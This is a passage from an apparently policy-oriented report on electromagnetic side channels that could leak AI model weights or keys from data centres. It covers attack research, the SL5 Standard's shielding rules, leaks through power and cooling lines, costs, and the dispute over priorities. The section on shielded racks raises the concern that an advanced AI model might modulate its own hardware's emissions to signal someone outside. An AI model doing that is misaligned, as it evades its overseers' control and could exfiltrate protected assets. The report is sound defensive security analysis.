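|---|---|---|---|
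| 1 metre | none | 2 million | 6 hours |
| 10 metres | 20 dB | 200 million | 23 days |
| 50 metres | 34 dB | 5 billion | 19 months |
| 10 metres, behind 100 dB of shielding | 120 dB | 2 × 10¹⁸ | about 600 million years |

On these figures, distance alone is weak protection against a state that can rent the building next door, while good shielding makes passive listening infeasible. The times are for recovering only a few weights whose neighbours the attacker already knows. The attacker might be able to reuse the same traces to recover other weights on the same chip, so a larger model would not necessarily take longer to record, but it would take more computing.

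Other chips in the hall would add noise. If 1,000 of them each contributed as much noise as the experiment already contained, the attacker would need about 1,000 times as many traces, so the added noise would provide 30 dB of protection. That protection would be useful but unreliable, as NSA found when one typewriter stood out from dozens of machines. A directional antenna could also favour one rack over the others. Xiao and colleagues found that a busy Wi-Fi access point a metre from their target reduced their accuracy on layers by only about 9 percentage points, though it was a single source of interference.

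The way companies run large models probably protects the weights more. They split a frontier model across many chips, so a thief who wanted the whole model would have to pick up signals from at least one chip holding each part. Xiao's team suggested using several antennas to separate the signals, but left this for future work. Servers also process requests from many customers together in batches. In some of its leakage tests on the RTX 4090, the Kraken team filled each batch with 32 or 128 copies of one input. But an attacker posing as a customer would know only their own part of a batch, and might not know which machine was processing it.

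### Injected signals

A passive listener can only receive what the target already radiates, but an attacker can also aim a radio wave at the target. Because components such as amplifiers and power converters are nonlinear, they mix the incoming wave with the signal they are already carrying. The device then radiates a wave that carries the secret signal at a frequency that travels well.

Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, demonstrated this on 11 household and office devices, including headphones, a desk phone, fans and lamps. They injected a signal and overheard speech from headphones through a 30 cm concrete wall, from just over a metre away. The longest range was 30 metres. Beckendorf (2026), in *Reviving TEMPEST Attacks With An Injected Signal*, noted that this took a power amplifier, though the one the team bought cost only $415. The wave has to travel to the device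 and back, so doubling the range takes 16 times the transmitter power.

Yan's team tested no AI chips, and the signals they stole were below about 20 kHz. A GPU runs at billions of cycles per second, so such a slow signal would blur together the effects of a huge number of weights. Encryption keys might be at more risk, since Genkin and colleagues extracted them from a band less than 100 kHz wide, but Yan's team did not test key extraction.

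Singling out one server would also be hard, because a data centre contains thousands of identical chips. Yan and colleagues could often tune to one device among many because different device models respond at different frequencies. But three headphones of the same model all responded at 942 MHz, and for identical devices the team had to re-aim the antenna. An eavesdropper's main advantage is being hard to detect, and transmitting gives that up. A defender who monitors the radio spectrum has a good chance of noticing a 10-watt signal.

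Injection can get around some shields. In *ShieldBypass*, Awal and Rahman (2026) covered a small processor board with three kinds of shielding. Passive measurements could no longer distinguish its programs, but reflections of an injected signal still could, at frequencies outside the band that the shields mainly blocked. The probe was right outside the shield, and it revealed only whether the processor was idle, blinking a light or doing heavy arithmetic. A shielded room would be much harder to probe because the signal would have to cross the wall twice, so 100 dB of shielding would weaken it by 200 dB at the frequencies the shielding covers.

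### Whether anyone could recover a whole model

In an April 2026 post on SIGARCH's blog, Computer Architecture Today, Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies these attacks at Binghamton University, argued that no existing side channel can reliably recover billions of weights. Rakin thought a more realistic goal was functional equivalence, a copy that gives the same answers on the inputs the attacker cares about. The attacker would steal the architecture and coarse facts about the weights, such as how many are zero or how many bits each uses, and fill in the rest by training.

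The experiments mostly support Rakin. BarraCUDA needed about six minutes of computing per 16-bit weight. At that speed, a network with 5 million weights would take 57 years on one machine but three weeks on a thousand. This fits BarraCUDA's view that a state could extract a small network in full. A trillion weights would take a thousand machines about 11,000 years. A language model is also harder to extract because each result mixes several weights.

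With Kraken, however, the number of traces needed per weight has fallen from millions to a few hundred thousand or fewer in little more than two years, and computing power now looks like the tighter limit. Better algorithms and cheaper chips could loosen that limit too, so Rakin's argument is more reliable about today's methods than about the next decade.

To get a functionally equivalent model, a thief would also have to train a copy, which would take much of the data and computing that stealing the weights would have saved. They could train it on the original model's answers, which anyone with an account can collect without intercepting electromagnetic emissions.

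### Defences on the chip

BarraCUDA suggests changes to the software that runs a model. Shuffling the order of the multiplications makes it hard to tell which moment in a trace belongs to which weight. Masking combines each value with random numbers so that the emissions no longer depend on the value. For some 16-bit models, the software could also start each running total from a secret number that is already part of the model, which would force an attacker to guess 32 bits together instead of 16.

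Masking slows the model down, which matters to a company that is short of computing power. Xiao's team proposed running dummy models alongside the real one, which also adds time, or jamming the leaked signal, which could disrupt Wi-Fi. Horvath and colleagues thought metal shielding would stop the distant attack by itself, but would be much harder to use against someone who can put a probe at the chip.

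## Emanations requirements for AI data centres, 2025 and 2026

Metal shielding would stop the distant attacks on AI chips, but few rules have required commercial data-centre owners to install it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models, and found that the standards rarely recommend sufficient emanations controls outside classified settings.

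One of those standards, NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls, covers emanations. Its control PE-19(1) requires organisations to protect their systems according to national emissions-security policy, depending on how the information is classified. A company could follow this control without shielding anything, because its model weights usually have no classification and the national policy is hard to identify. In *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memo for Senator Ron Wyden, Jaikaran and Benson (2026) looked for a uniform TEMPEST policy across the federal government and could not find one.

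### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 to give AI companies the option of reaching RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart (2025, *Security*) described it in a May 2025 talk as a group of about 40 people. By March 2026 its technical side alone had about 100, including engineers from frontier companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators.

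That month the group published version 0.1 of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) thanked security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but noted that contributors did not necessarily endorse the contents, so the draft does not commit any company to shielding.

The assumed attacker belongs to RAND's top class of attackers, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The main intended user is a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would make extreme isolation easier to afford.

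Under the draft, any system with a network path to protected information must be in a red zone, a hardened enclosure built to the SCIF rules. Systems in black zones have no such path. The red-zone network has no connection to outside networks, though it can link several sites over encrypted lines.

Machines with direct access to the weights sit in weight enclaves, which are more isolated parts of that network. An enclave must fit in one building and run only tested and signed code. There is a physical limit on how much data can leave the enclave over the network, and larger transfers must go on encrypted discs or other media.

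The requirements on emanations are short:

- **Construction:** Red zones need TEMPEST countermeasures according to TEMPEST/1-92, designed into the building as far as practicable.
- **Radio shielding:** The shielding must keep electromagnetic signals inside the perimeter.
- **Power conditioning:** Dedicated equipment must prevent an eavesdropper from learning about the computation through the power line.
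- **Wired equipment:** Red zones may contain no wireless devices.
- **Shielded racks:** Enclave systems that process protected models need racks that meet NSA 94-106, which the draft gives as 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, or an equivalent.
- **PE-19(1):** The draft keeps NIST's control and adds the shielding and power conditioning that the control leaves out.

Red zones also need sound insulation and may have windows only where safety codes require them. Cables carrying enclave traffic out of a red zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit.

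Thiergart and colleagues ask for shielded racks inside an already shielded building, partly as a second layer and partly because of a newer concern that an advanced AI model might vary its own hardware's emissions to communicate with someone outside. This covert channel would require no human intruder, and the rack would be the first barrier to the signal.

The rack requirement is the most useful of these because NSA 94-106 is public and a contractor can test a rack against it. The reference to TEMPEST/1-92 is less helpful because that standard covers laboratory tests of equipment, not room construction. NSTISS's guidance on red/black installation and its instruction on protecting facilities would fit better, but the draft cites neither.

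The encrypted links between sites have a similar weakness. Each link needs two encryptors from different suppliers, validated to FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. An encryptor has plain data on one side and encrypted data on the other, as Bell's leaky mixer did. Jaikaran and Benson noted that the 2001 version of the standard mentioned TEMPEST but the current version, from 2019, does not. The certificate is therefore not evidence that a device's emanations are weak. The Task Force has left open whether these devices need the NSA's stricter Type 1 approval.

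The draft also lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager, instead of the government, accredit the building. In Appendix A, the draft asks whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. This doubt is especially serious for emanations because a company's officer may lack access to the limits and intelligence that a government TEMPEST specialist would use.

Appendix A leaves other basic questions open. The Task Force has not yet decided which TEMPEST zone a red zone belongs to, or how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several red zones share. It is unsure whether enclaves need their own racks, rooms or buildings, and whether the racks need the full 100 dB.

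### What other organisations ask for

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft SP 800-239, does not mention emanations or TEMPEST. It mentions side channels only as a risk of sharing hardware between customers and as a way to steal credentials from the small controllers that manage servers remotely. The omission is partly due to scope, because the draft covers the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling to a separate effort. However, chips and the attacks that extract information from them are within its scope.

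Further requirements may follow. NIST's (2026) programme for a July workshop included a talk by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force on "AI705", an adaptation of the SCIF rules that covers emanations protection for frontier data centres. RAND presented a standard for SL3, which is below the level where its 2024 measures against emanations begin. Tomlinson, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presented a framework for a data-centre security standard.

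In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND also proposed SL5 sites designed from scratch only to run trained models. They rely on strict partitioning, data diodes (devices that let data flow in only one direction) and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND considers these sites buildable today and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

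Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, described a similar approach in March. They accepted delays and intermittent service in exchange for a design with fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and as few people on site as possible. Fixed software would make covert channels harder to set up, but it would not reduce accidental emissions.

In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich drew on 21 experts and judged that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels. Independent researchers can't easily check this because chip designs are secret. Grunewald and Gershovich want governments to fund research on hardening AI chips, for example through the US defence research agency DARPA. A chip with weaker emanations would help even against a probe inside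 the building, where the walls offer no protection, but it could take years to reach a data centre.

Brass Gershovich also led RAND's 2026 work on protecting the ideas behind AI models, which calls for shielding at a lower security level than RAND's 2024 report on weights did. The 2026 work includes radio shielding, deliberate noise and monitoring for radio side channels at level 4, and isolated facilities with emanation shielding at level 5.

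### Whether 60 dB would be enough

The Task Force's uncertainty about 100 dB matters because shielding installed during construction typically reaches 100 dB or more, while a retrofit typically achieves about 60 dB. Ready-made cabinets may also fall short of 100 dB. Spectrum Control's *EMSEC Cabinets* lists a guaranteed minimum of 60 dB for the standard range.

The missing 40 dB hardly matters against a passive listener trying to steal the weights. Under the assumptions used earlier to extend Kraken's test, an antenna 10 metres away behind 60 dB of shielding would need about 60,000 years to collect enough traces to recover a few weights.

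A planted transmitter is a harder case. Suppose it can send 100 kilobits per second without shielding, as the memory-chip transmitter did through concrete, and its signal arrives as strong as the noise. Once shielding makes the signal much weaker than the noise, the Shannon–Hartley limit falls in proportion to signal power, so each further 10 dB of shielding cuts the maximum rate about tenfold.

| Shielding | Maximum rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a tenth of a 500-gigabyte model |
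|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 kilobits/s | 3 milliseconds | 46 days |
| 60 dB | 0.14 bits/s | 30 minutes | 88,000 years |
| 100 dB | 0.000014 bits/s | 7 months | 880 million years |

On these figures, 60 dB protects the weights but not a key. Even at 100 dB, a transmitter 100 times as powerful could send the key out in about two days.

A company could also combine two weaker shields, a rack cabinet and a room, since their attenuation roughly adds up. A 60 dB cabinet in a room retrofitted to 60 dB might weaken the signals reaching a listener outside by about 120 dB. Only the cabinet would shield against an antenna inside the room.

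### Openings for air, water and power

An AI rack needs a great deal of cooling and electricity, and every opening for them can weaken the shield. Openings for air are the easiest to protect. Builders can cover a vent with a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes, since a metal tube blocks radio waves whose wavelength is more than about twice its width. At frequencies well below this cutoff, a square tube attenuates a wave by about 27 × L/w decibels, where L is the tube's length and w its width. Tubes 5 mm wide and 2 cm long would provide about 100 dB up to 10 GHz. The honeycomb resists airflow, so the vents must be larger or the fans stronger, and each panel adds a seam that can leak.

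Optical fibre can pass through a similar tube, but power cables need filters. These filters normally block everything above a certain frequency and let through everything below it, including any stray signal, according to Power Systems Design's *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres*.

MIRI calculated how much data could escape that way. Commercial TEMPEST filters typically let through a band of several kilohertz. With 10 kHz available, a planted transmitter could in theory send 10 to 67 kilobits per second over each cable, depending on the noise. A group of eight Nvidia racks has 64 such cables, which together could carry 640 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second. At those rates, sending out a 500-gigabyte model would take 11 to 72 days.

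Those are upper limits, and an attacker would need to control what happens on every cable. Still, a room with well-shielded walls could leak a whole model through its power supply. The SL5 draft requires power conditioning but gives no figure for it, so this requirement is much harder to check than the one for racks.

Cooling water can also carry data out of the enclosure. MIRI estimated that a hidden transmitter could send hundreds of kilobits per second through the water as electrical signals, and both the water and its pipes carry ultrasound. MIRI proposes connecting metal pipes electrically to the enclosure and letting the water fall through air into a plastic tank, which breaks the continuous column of water.

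### Cost and upkeep

MIRI's design for inspectors surrounds each group of eight racks with a sheet-metal box, runs cables and air through conduits with at least two right-angled bends, and adds power filters, sensors and jammers. The parts would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. On this estimate, protecting 100,000 chips at 72 per rack would take $6 million to $26 million in parts, for racks worth about $5.6 billion.

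MIRI's cost figure is not an estimate for an SL5 building. It assumes mass production and excludes guards and inspections. The design allows a leak of a few kilobits per second because meeting the NSA specification around AI racks would be complex. MIRI also assumed an opponent who loses as soon as inspectors catch it cheating, whereas a foreign intelligence service that gets caught can try again.

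Even at ten times the cost, the parts would come to 1% to 5% of the price of the racks. That makes it hard to accept the conclusion of a panel hosted by Bastille, a wireless-security company, that shielding a data centre is too expensive. The panel preferred monitoring for unauthorised radio signals, in which Bastille has a commercial interest.

The panel's point about upkeep is stronger, because seals degrade and AI racks need frequent attention. Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures at large AI sites as daily and sometimes hourly events. A shielded rack gives no protection while it is open for a repair, and each opening wears the seal. A company would have to test its racks regularly to know whether they still provided the rated 100 dB of shielding.

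### The dispute over priority

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts whose views divided roughly by career. Some from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether emanation shielding and similar physical measures were necessary or worth the cost. Most of those from the intelligence community thought such measures essential for protection against states. They may know of operations that the others do not.

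The sceptics have the better evidence about what attackers do now. Jaikaran and Benson concluded that ordinary cyberattacks work so well that attackers rarely need to collect data indirectly. They added that distance and the many machines running at once already give data centres some protection. Participants in the RAND study rated spies and careless employees as highly feasible routes to AI secrets for every class of attacker.

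Publicly known breaches also suggest that a state has little reason to start by intercepting emanations, since even one person may be able to get into a frontier AI company. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich cite Chinese state hackers who stayed inside critical American networks for months or even years, and a significant breach at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI did not report the breach to the authorities because it believed the attacker was acting alone.

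But emanations leave no comparable record. Boak's argument applies to a company that follows the SL5 draft, because an air-gapped network with capped output would push a determined state towards suppliers, staff and physical collection. Jaikaran and Benson accept that passive collection could sometimes suit a foreign service, since it avoids the risk of the target finding planted malware.

The choice is harder because companies must plan buildings and chips years ahead, which is why Thiergart and colleagues included both in the first version of their standard. They want companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is too little time to rebuild a data centre. IAPS also warned that adding security to a finished site costs more and sometimes does not work.

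Shielding could wait if the only threat were an antenna in the next building, since a 60 dB retrofit would defeat it. The case for shielding early is stronger for the power supply, which is difficult to rearrange once the hall is running, and for keys, where the extra 40 dB could lengthen the time needed to leak one from half an hour to months. In both cases, the danger comes mainly from a planted transmitter. To plant one, a state would usually need a supplier, an insider or a software flaw, and sceptics want companies to close those routes first.
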